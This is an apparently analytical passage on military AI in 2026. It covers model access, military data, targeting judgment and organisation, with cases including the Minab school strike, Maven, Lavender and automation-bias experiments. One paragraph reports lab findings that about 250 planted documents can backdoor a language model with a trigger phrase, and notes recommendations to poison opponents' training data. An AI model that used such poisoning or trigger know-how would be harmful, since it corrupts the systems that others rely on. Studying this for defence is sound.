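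The newest general models can also be unreliable. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Models have changed since then, but the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for fielding new ones leaves little time to find out how each one fails. An army using an older model could use the extra time to test it, and might end up with the more trustworthy system.

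Kane and Chaudhry describe how US Central Command used Claude, from the American company Anthropic, through Maven to generate and prioritise targets for the first day of the Iran war, at the end of February. If open-weight models trail by four to eight months, any government can now download one that is, in general terms, roughly as capable as the model used for those strikes. It would still need the satellite coverage, the software around the model and the bombers.

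If usable prediction doubles every year, an eight-month lead gives a state 1.6 times as much prediction as its rival. Under the formula for combining prediction with weapons, that lead raises the output of an army with a P of 10 and an A of 1 by 3.5 percent when σ is one half and by 43 percent when σ is 2. The doubling rate is a guess, but the contrast doesn't depend on it much. A lead of a few months matters a lot only where prediction can substitute for other inputs. Attacks on computer networks may be one such case because software carries out most of the attack.

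### Who may use the best models

A state can also lose access to a good model because the model's owner objects to how the state uses it. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell into dispute when Anthropic tried to enforce limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose leading models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. A military has little choice if its only cleared vendor refuses, but it can switch if it has cleared several.

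The Pentagon could respond in this way only because several American companies make models of similar quality, so the episode supports the idea that prediction is becoming easy to replace. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the department did not expand its testing facilities, workforce or legal staff to match. It also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends more on how widely a force integrates a capability than on being first to field the most advanced system.

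The Pentagon uses Maven for integration. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official who said that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make it a permanent programme by the end of the fiscal year. The number of users doesn't establish that they use the system well, but it suggests that the department now depends less on any one model and more on Palantir.

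Even the Pentagon is short of computing power that it can use. James Mazol, a defence official, called compute one of the department's biggest challenges because it can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. The department was asking Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a programme with data centres that the government would own and contractors would run.

Few smaller states can afford to train a leading model, so they rent one from a foreign company or download an open-weight one. A government that rents can lose access overnight, as the Pentagon might have, and would be less likely than the Pentagon to find seven replacements. A government that downloads the weights can keep them whatever the developer later decides and adapt them to its needs, but it still needs somewhere to run them. American companies publish some open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and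 Google's Gemma 4, but the best have tended to come from China. CAISI judged that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, which leaves American allies to choose between a better Chinese model and a weaker one from home or the United States.

### Attacks on data centres

In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a facility in Bahrain. All three belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other organisations. In September, Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported that AWS could not restart several of the sites.

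AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of buildings, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. This protection depends on the zones not all failing together. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that damage in Bahrain spread across several zones and effectively took the whole region offline. In the Emirates, AWS could not recover one zone of three. Customers with copies of their data elsewhere could move their work to other regions, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Those who kept everything in the ruined zones lost it permanently. The Emirates have since considered putting data centres underground.

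The attacks hit commercial customers and did not stop the American bombing, which went on for 38 days. They mattered more for showing that Iran did not need comparable AI to take a region's cloud computing out of service. The outage lasted more than six months, far longer than the bombing. Clancy and Naugle list such strikes, along with cyberattacks and economic pressure, among the ways a state can act against a rival's AI. Export controls also target the supply of computing, but they take months or years to have an effect.

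Mazol wants computing power in the Pentagon's priority theatres, and in containers near the front, so that forces can use it nearby. This would also put it within range of enemy weapons. An army can copy a model's weights to a safe country in hours, but it can't replace a building full of accelerators that quickly. A force that loses its link to distant data centres may have only the models that run on the computers it carries.

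### How much advantage prediction still offers

Access to AI prediction varies between states, but the differences in quality between the United States and China look too small to give either much advantage. A lag of four to eight months probably matters little for sorting images, planning supply or drafting target lists, where testing and local data matter more than having the newest model. It can matter for hacking, and perhaps for other work done almost entirely by software. A lead of several years would matter more, but nothing in the 2026 estimates points to one.

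States differ less in the quality of their prediction than in how much they can produce and whether they can keep producing it under attack. An army with good models but few accelerators can make fewer predictions, and one that keeps all its accelerators in two buildings near the coast could lose them in an attack. Here the United States has a real advantage over China and a much bigger one over smaller states, although a shortage of secure computing power limits what it can do with classified data.

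The November rule is the main reason this conclusion is tentative. If Z.AI releases GLM-5.5 early in 2027 and it comes within a few months of the American frontier, the rule will have delayed China only briefly. If Chinese releases slow to one a year and the gap grows to more than a year, the United States will again have AI prediction that China lacks, at least until Chinese chipmakers catch up.

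## Data: what military prediction needs and who has it

Two armies can download the same model and still get predictions of very different quality, because each has to supply its own data. If their models are nearly equal, the army with better data might have the advantage.

### What armies collect

| Kind of data | What an army does with it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Target databases | Looks up what stands at a location and who uses it | A site changes and nobody corrects the entry |
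| Sensor streams: imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications | Finds what is there now | Clouds, jamming or concealment interrupt them |
| Labelled combat footage | Trains software to recognise vehicles, weapons and people | The labels are wrong, or the enemy changes equipment |
| Logistics records | Forecasts which parts will break and what units will need | Wartime use looks nothing like peacetime use |

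A label identifies what an example shows, such as "launcher" for one image and "water tanker" for another. Software learns to tell the two apart by training on many labeled images.

In the Iran war, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified the American unit best placed to strike each target, which requires good data on one's own forces as well as the enemy's.

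Data lose value as they age. If 2 percent of the buildings on a target list change use each year, about 20 of every 1,000 entries will be wrong after one year and about 130 after seven. Software that matches coordinates to the list perfectly will still reproduce these errors.

Information about people and vehicles can be out of date within minutes. In 2007 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, responded to roadside bombs in Iraq with a system called Real Time Regional Gateway. It combined intercepts with satellite images, material from raids and reports from troops. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman 2026) reports that processing this data inside Iraq cut the time it took to reach soldiers from days or weeks to hours or even minutes.

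The scarcest data may be feedback on whether predictions were right. Goldman and Grossman attribute part of AI's strength at writing code to the huge amount of code online and the ease of checking whether it works. War provides much less data, and its predictions are much harder to check. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 night raid by American special forces on the Syrian compound of the Islamic State's leader. Maven's software spotted a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside died, and the third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the American military rejected his claim. If its records still list the men as fighters, any software trained on those records will learn that the detection was correct.

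### Why more data can add little

A rough statistical rule is that the error caused by having too few examples shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. Large AI models often improve more slowly than that. Suppose software trained on 10,000 labelled images of vehicles in one region makes this kind of error 10 percent of the time. Under the rule, another 30,000 images would cut the rate to 5 percent, but cutting it to 2.5 percent would take 120,000 more.

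Suppose another army trains on images from a different region, where the vehicles, soil and camouflage look different, and this mismatch adds 8 percentage points to its software's error rate. Even with 160,000 images, the software is wrong 10.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than software trained on 10,000 local images. Adding more foreign images can never bring the error rate below 8 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why the size of an archive is a poor measure of its military value.

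Civilian surveillance footage has the same problem. City cameras are fixed, usually have good light, and film people who mostly aren't hiding from them, while a drone over a battlefield moves, often works at night, and looks for people who are hiding to avoid being killed. Footage from one war may also transfer badly to another. American drones over Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia mostly watched small groups of fighters who could do little to stop them. In a war with China, drones would have to find mobile launchers among thousands of ordinary lorries, probably under heavy jamming and with air defences keeping them away.

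A developer can train a large model on images of every kind and then adjust it with a much smaller set from the theatre, a step called fine-tuning. Goldman and Grossman note that fine-tuning needs far less computing power than the original training, and that carefully prepared data can let a small, specialised model match or beat a much larger one. A state can therefore get by with fewer local images, but it still needs some, and it needs people who can label them correctly.

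Local footage doesn't guarantee good results either. Maven's models for Somalia were trained on thousands of hours of drone video from that country, and American forces there had them from December 2017. Shabibi found no evidence that they reduced harm to civilians, but his comparison is inconclusive because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used the software.

### Who holds what

The United States probably has the broadest collection of military data. It has satellites, aircraft and listening stations around the world, and two decades of operational records that the Department of War says no rival can replicate. Many of those records come from counterterrorism, which is a poor guide to fighting a large modern army. The Iran war has added data on thousands of strikes against a state with missiles, drones and a navy. How much the Pentagon learns from them depends on how honestly it records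 the results.

Ukraine has the densest record of a large war between modern armies. In December 2024 Reuters reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had gathered two million hours of footage since 2022. The footage shows Russian vehicles in all weather, under nets and trees, often up to the moment a weapon hits them, which supplies some of the feedback that most military data lack.

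Ukraine treats this archive as something to bargain with. In January 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a system to let allies train their AI on the country's combat data. The terms strongly affect how much advantage Ukraine and its allies each gain. If an ally trains its model inside a Ukrainian system and takes away only the trained model, Ukraine can charge again for next year's footage or cut the ally off. If the ally takes a copy of the data, it needs Ukraine only for updates. In both cases the allies gain ground on states outside the arrangement. Russia is one of those states, but it has its own footage of the war.

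China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. It collects an enormous amount of data in peacetime, and Goldman and Grossman cite its social credit system as an attempt to capture all relevant data on people living in China. Little of that would help to find an American submarine or a dispersed air unit. China's forces constantly watch American and Taiwanese ships and aircraft near their coast, which gives them good data from the right theatre. But they have no comparable record of how American and Taiwanese forces behave when they are shooting, hiding or taking losses. America also lacks this kind of data on China's forces.

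### The race for "analytic superiority"

Emily Goldman is a strategist at the National Security Agency, and Robert Grossman is a data scientist at the University of Chicago. They think militaries are wrong to compete for the most powerful model and should compete instead for "analytic superiority". By this they mean being better than an adversary at collecting and processing data, building models from it and putting those models into working military systems, while stopping the adversary from doing the same.

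Goldman and Grossman arrange the work as a diamond with four corners: computing infrastructure, modelling, operations and, at the top, a strategy for choosing which problems deserve the effort. A project can fail at any corner. The data may be poor, the model may never leave the laboratory, or soldiers may get too little training to use it. In armed forces, separate organisations usually run each part, which makes the links between them weak. Goldman and Grossman complain that the Pentagon's January AI memorandum concentrates on computing and models, offers no framework for moving models into operations, and has no analytic strategy.

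The best evidence offered for the claim that a "good enough" model in the field beats a better one in a laboratory comes from drones in Ukraine. Russian jammers were cutting the radio link between pilots and their drones. In 2024 Ukraine began using software that locks onto the pixels showing the target and steers the drone there, so the pilot needs the link only until the drone gets close. Expensive weapons had used the technique since the 1970s. Ukraine gained from putting it into cheap drones in large numbers, which fits the claim. In 2025 Russia regained an advantage by controlling drones through fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam.

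The Russian reply also exposes a weakness in the concept of analytic superiority. Goldman and Grossman count the cable as better "analytic infrastructure", but it is a spool of glass fibre, and Russia needed factories to make it in quantity. If analytic superiority includes such hardware, it covers nearly everything an army does well and doesn't help a government decide whether to spend its next billion on data or on drones. Goldman and Grossman's narrower point, that data are of little use until an organisation connects them to a decision, holds up better.

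### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Teachers had just learned of the war and were calling parents to collect their children. Many parents had half an hour or less to get there, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16 a.m. and the second less than a minute later.

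The building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) used satellite pictures to show that it had been fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016, and that nearby watchtowers were gone. US Central Command, which ran the war, targeted the site using coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) record that still listed it as military.

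According to press reports summarised in a letter from about two dozen Democratic senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), a US analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative target database. Staff looked at the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database entry.

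The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The DIA's automated replacement is years behind schedule. The imagery behind the strike was seven years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times and the New York Times. Some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

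Three anonymous sources told CNN, as Common Dreams recounts, that the target-development software also warned senior officers that the intelligence on proposed Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of them said commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they wanted target lists ready for the start of the war. The Pentagon has not confirmed these accounts. If they are accurate, the staff could have known the record was unreliable without knowing what was wrong with it.

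AI's part is much less certain. Maven, which includes Anthropic's Claude, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but nobody has shown publicly whether the school was one of them. Central Command declined to comment on this when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on the strike in March. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who had failed to update the data. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Both accounts could be right if staff trusted a list that software had assembled from a bad record.

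AI might also have prevented the strike. Semafor describes computer vision that compares old and new satellite images of a site and detects changes such as a new wall. Reviewers normally request this check only after they notice something odd, and reviewers with outdated information had little reason to request it. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Some targeting experts now want software to compare every target automatically with public services such as Google Maps. Each comparison would take few resources, so prediction can replace some of the labour of keeping a database current.

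The death counts vary:

| Source of the count | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, early count | 182 | 168 |
| Senators' letter, July, citing press reports | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including a six-month-old foetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | At least 157, all named | 123 |

The two lowest totals come from the most careful work. The prosecutor revised an earlier figure of 168 after detailed inquiries that included DNA tests, and Airwars identified the victims it counted by name from many separate sources. By the senators' account, even the lower figures would make this the deadliest American attack on civilians since 1991.

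By 11 March, a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault for the strike, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that day that a formal investigation had begun. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April, which Central Command kept. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and the State Department said the mission's report was not credible. By mid-October, advisers to the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had told staff that the American report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had apparently still not released it by early December.

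The delay hurt the military as well as the families. American forces assess a strike in three stages. In the first two, analysts determine whether the weapon hit its intended target and what it damaged. They finished both for Minab within a week. In the third, usually the DIA's job, analysts examine all available intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider mission. Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. His sources said Central Command had also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. A US official disputed the criticism, saying the investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

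One of Cohen's sources connected the missing review to a third-stage DIA assessment from 2025, which contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The White House was furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. If that made officers reluctant to order honest assessments, the United States was depriving itself of feedback.

### How opponents attack the data

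An enemy can hide, build fakes, change its habits or corrupt the data that software learns from. Fakes are often the cheapest option. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of HIMARS, the American truck-mounted rocket launcher, and that they had drawn at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their locations to ships in the Black Sea, as they would have for real launchers.

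Decoys can undo a large technical improvement. In the earlier example, the software found 95 of 100 launchers and wrongly flagged only 10 of 10,000 other vehicles, so 90 percent of its flags were correct. Suppose the enemy sets up 100 decoys, and 90 of them fool the software. The flags would cover 95 launchers, 10 ordinary vehicles and 90 decoys, and only 49 percent would be correct. The enemy would have cancelled the whole benefit of cutting false alarms to a tenth for the price of 100 wooden trucks.

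Decoys can also corrupt the attacker's records. An American diplomat told the Post that Russia claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS than the United States had sent. If an army records the decoys it destroys as launchers and trains its next model on those records, the model will learn to identify decoys as launchers.

Changing habits works for a different reason, which is that software can fail on behaviour missing from its training data. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes how American engineers spent several days teaching a detection system to recognise US Marines, then asked the Marines to approach it without being noticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked up disguised as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. A human guard would probably have noticed the box. The engineers could correct the system for each trick once they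 had seen it, but in a war they would first learn of a trick when an enemy had used it successfully.

Poisoning means planting false examples in an opponent's training data. Goldman and Grossman recommend it, along with placing hidden software in an opponent's computers before a conflict starts. Public cases from war are hard to find, partly because a victim may not notice and has good reason to keep quiet. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported laboratory tests in which about 250 planted documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The number was roughly the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, though the larger had trained on over 20 times as much text. A bigger archive may therefore offer little protection, and an army that trains on data from allies has to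 trust their checks as well as its own.

### How far data can decide advantage

Good military data are scarce. Any government can get general images and text, but few have recent, correctly labelled examples of a particular enemy at war. Holdings are also very unequal, although no state leads in everything. The United States has the widest coverage, Ukraine and Russia know the most about drone warfare, and China has good peacetime coverage of its own region.

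It is harder to judge how easily rivals can copy data. Spies can steal an archive and allies can share one, as Ukraine has begun to do. But nobody can copy footage that hasn't been recorded yet, and collecting it takes sensors over the battlefield and people to label what they record. However, an army that enters a war without such data starts collecting it on the first day, and its enemy's older records lose value as both sides adapt. The exchange between pixel-locking and fibre-optic drones took about a year, which suggests that a data advantage may last months in fast-changing kinds of fighting. It could last longer for things that change slowly, such as the sound of a submarine's engines.

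Better data mostly improve prediction, so their benefits are limited in the same way as those of better models when a state lacks weapons or the capacity to make decisions. Data would matter most in a short war between well-armed states if one side started with much better knowledge of the other's forces and had enough weapons to exploit it.

At Minab the United States already had the analyst's note and the satellite pictures, and its software had reportedly flagged the record as old. The United States lacked a connection between two databases and someone willing to delay a target list until the checks were done, and more sensors would not have supplied either.

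## Judgment: deciding what predictions are for

Delaying a target list means letting some real targets escape in order to avoid bombing a school. That is a judgment, and somebody needs the authority and time to make it. Armies make some of these judgments before the fighting starts and write them down as rules. They leave the rest to whoever is on duty. As AI makes prediction easier, more cases need a decision, which puts pressure on both the rules and the people on duty.

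### Rules written in advance

Rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may fire, are the best-known written judgments. Commanders also keep no-strike lists of hospitals and embassies, rank types of target by priority, and limit how many civilian deaths an officer may risk without asking a superior. Each rule fixes part of B and C, the benefit of hitting the right target and the harm of hitting the wrong one, so a general can change what a whole army does by changing one number.

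Rules also determine how many people an army needs. Suppose one officer can judge 25 unclear cases in a shift.

| Vehicles flagged per shift | Share that rules settle | Cases left over | Officers needed | Pairs of officers who might disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 4 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 90% | 500 | 20 | 190 |
| 5,000 | 98% | 100 | 4 | 6 |

When better software flags five times as many vehicles, an army that needed four officers to judge them needs twenty, and keeping their decisions consistent becomes much harder. Better rules can bring the number back to four. But an army learns to write such rules mostly by working through hard cases, so the rules and the officers' case-by-case judgment depend on each other.

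Rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes this to a chain of machine and human failures, including an error by the automated system and an established practice of leaving it on its automatic settings. The missiles could launch without anyone making a new bad decision.

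Judging each case as it comes avoids that problem but creates others. General Charles Krulak of the US Marines wrote in 1999 about the "strategic corporal", a junior soldier whose choices in one street can affect a whole war. Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI makes this corporal's job even more demanding, since the corporal must decide whether the data behind a prediction are reliable, whether acting on it serves the mission, and sometimes how to reprogram the system. They also expect friction, because when more people have a say in a decision, more people can block it. Commanders may hesitate, or factions may trade favours and justify the result as national security.

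### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted evidence that AI can shrink a headquarters comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed a version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The software highlights images for analysts, passes a proposed target up to a commander and across to a firing unit, and returns pictures of the damage. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

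The comparison is between an exercise and a war. Probasco relied on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and published no performance figures because the system is in use. The count of 20 people also excludes the engineers at the 21 or more companies that worked on the software. The corps has probably saved a great deal of labour, but it's hard to say how much of the hundredfold difference would remain against an enemy who hides, jams signals and shoots back.

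Its leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If all 20 people did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is plenty of time to judge a tank in an open field but very little for a vehicle parked beside a clinic, so the goal makes sense only if rules have already settled most cases.

Probasco thinks the achievement was perhaps more organisational than technical. The corps worked in 90-day cycles that ended in exercises, so soldiers found out quickly whether a change had helped. When an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, they noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work, knew artillery, AI and government contracting, a combination Probasco considers critical. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, measured progress by how efficiently the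 corps found and hit targets, not by software milestones. Another army could buy similar software, but it would also need people and habits like these.

### Machine plans and human plans

The US Air Force has tested AI on planning in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software developers and officers work side by side for about two weeks. The Department of War reported that in the second experiment, in 2025, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with humans. That is about 300 solutions per problem, and an officer who spent a minute on each would need about five hours to read the solutions to one problem. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted the Air Force's enthusiastic press release with the more measured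 view of a general who discussed the results and stressed that a human still has to decide whether a plan is right.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, seven teams built tools for American, Canadian and British officers, who had to plan operations such as long-range strikes or moving aircraft to new bases. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to draw up plans, of which 48 percent were viable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable.

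Several features of the test favoured the software. The Air Force compared its best tool with typical people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that Air Force training does not usually cover such a scenario, so the problems were unfamiliar to the officers. The organisers could not fully simulate the weather and had people add its effects by hand. One American participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Even so, the gap was large, and better-prepared officers would probably have narrowed but not closed it.

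The experiment counted a plan as viable if it could work within the commander's intent, so it tested planning after somebody had decided what the operation was for. A plan can put aircraft in the right place with enough fuel and still have them bomb a bridge that the government would rather leave standing.

The Air Force has continued the tests, and in July 2026 it reported faster decisions and better cooperation between people and machines in a related battle-management experiment (Host 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). The latest DASH put a Space Force officer in charge of a crew that included Air Force battle managers. Its organisers said that both services have difficulty choosing priorities from masses of data under time pressure (Edwards 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). If so, one set of tools might serve both. *Will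 airmen trust AI?* (Tucker 2026) reports that getting commanders and crews comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

Planners have found in practice that quick plans can hide the decision they are supposed to support. Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, used Maven with one of Anthropic's models to draft a campaign plan. The command has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance and carry out policy, often all at once. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026), Denzel recalls that the software kept producing tidy accounts of the command's purpose, each favouring one role at the expense of another. The planners compared where each account broke down, then recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities.

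Denzel found the software useful because it produced alternatives so easily that the planners could see which choice they had been avoiding. A less careful staff might have briefed the first tidy version. He thinks the scarce resource in a headquarters is now the willingness to say no. This is one planner's account of one unusual command, but it fits the DASH results, in which people had far more options than they could examine.

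AI drafting may also narrow the gap between good and mediocre staffs. *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* (Silver, Sick et al., 2026) cites a study in which AI raised the performance of below-average workers by 43 percent and of above-average workers by 17 percent. Armies with weak staffs would gain most at drafting, and competent paperwork would no longer set one army apart from another. How well an army chooses its priorities still would, unless models learn to do that too.

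### Lavender, Gospel and the seconds spent on approval

Israel's war in Gaza provided the most disputed case of people approving machine recommendations. Israeli forces used Gospel to suggest buildings to strike and Lavender to identify people as suspected militants. The Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) repeats an estimate that Gospel works at least 50 times faster than human analysts. The estimate comes from an interview NPR published in December 2023 with Tal Mimran, an Israeli law lecturer who had worked on targeting. He estimated that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and that the software could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. His figures are an informed guess and don't measure the quality of the suggestions.

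In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said a check had found it wrong about 10 percent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in just over five 40-hour weeks, and at the reported error rate roughly 3,700 of them would be mistakes. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants in this way. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

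In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say the story that officers approved Lavender's targets within seconds is probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept. This does not make the software the cause, because on their account the crucial judgment came earlier, when commanders decided how sure they had to be before killing somebody.

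Commanders also decided how many bystanders they were prepared to kill. The officers who spoke to +972 said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. Such an order fixes C in advance and gives lower-ranking officers more authority. An army with the same software and a limit of one would have carried out very different strikes, even if its officers had spent the same time on each.

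### Whether people follow bad advice

If people approve whatever the software suggests, an army has automated its judgment without meaning to. Psychologists call this automation bias, relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled the computer.

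Horowitz and Kahn tested for both tendencies in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those who knew a little more and 16 percent for those who knew most. People with a little knowledge of AI may therefore be the most likely to rely on it too much, although these figures also include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one.

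In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They estimate that cadets followed the AI when it was wrong 8.3 percent of the time, against 18.2 percent for the civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been through extensive testing, while the civilians hardly reacted to that information.

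The experiment can't establish that military training explains the difference between the cadets and the civilians. West Point selects its students, and they got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the civilians, who did little better than chance. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores. In their adjusted results, knowing more about AI was not associated with fewer mistakes, so AI lessons are a less likely explanation than something else about the cadets or their education.

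They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than blind trust. That figure is probably too high, because the 516 rounds counted for the cadets seem to include rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change the answer. The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, with AI advice in four ninths of them, which would produce about 524 rounds with advice in total.

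A student who looks at an aircraft for ten seconds is also under different pressure from a targeting officer whose general wants a full list by morning. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that an army could order its staff to trust software too much, and even well-calibrated officers would then pass on the software's mistakes. The cadets' results suggest that such errors are not inevitable, so armies that select and train people well may have an advantage. The results don't establish how large that advantage would be in a war.

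### Why organisation might decide

The political scientist Stephen Biddle made the general argument in *Military Power* (2004), before modern AI. He holds that numbers and technology explain less about who wins battles than "force employment", the way armies use what they have. Since the First World War, he argues, soldiers have survived modern firepower only by dispersing, using cover, moving in small groups and coordinating different weapons. Small groups that move independently need junior leaders who can decide for themselves. Armies that can't fight this way suffer much more from better weapons than those that can, so new technology widens the gap between good and bad organisations.

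Biddle's cases include Operation Goodwood, the British attack near Caen in July 1944. The British had far more tanks and aircraft but failed to break through the deep German defences. His evidence comes mostly from land battles between conventional armies, and drones that see nearly everything near the front may have made cover and movement harder than he assumed. His most relevant point here is that an army can have excellent equipment and use it badly.

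Lindsay applied a similar idea to computers in *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020), arguing that information systems help when the organisation suits the problem. The Royal Air Force had a stable problem in 1940, because German bombers had to cross the sea and everyone agreed that the aim was to shoot them down. Standard procedures for turning radar reports into orders worked very well. The same kind of discipline did harm in western Iraq, where Lindsay served with an American special operations unit. The unit's data systems were good at finding individuals to raid, so it kept raiding, although the war there depended heavily on local politics.

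Lindsay extended this argument to AI in 2023. Companies train AI on many repeated transactions, which courts and contracts keep orderly. War, by contrast, is rare, and the enemy breaks the rules on purpose. An army that has already standardised its work can therefore use AI in more places than a rival that hasn't. Lindsay cites President Reagan's 1980s plan for automated missile defence as a warning about automating work that hasn't been standardised. Its designers wanted computers because interception left people too little time, but the systems and decisions that automation required proved frustrating.

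Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, are less certain which form of organisation is best. In *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?* (2025), Burdette and colleagues treat centralised versus decentralised command as one of four contests that AI could reshape. AI can give a general a better view of the whole battlefield, which favours central control. It can also do analysts' work for a company of soldiers cut off from headquarters, which favours delegation. Silver and colleagues prefer delegation, and recommend putting AI wherever an organisation makes its decisions and moving those decisions down the chain of command where the mission permits. They argue that in highly centralised structures the tools may only ever be used for advice.

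### The United States, China and Ukraine

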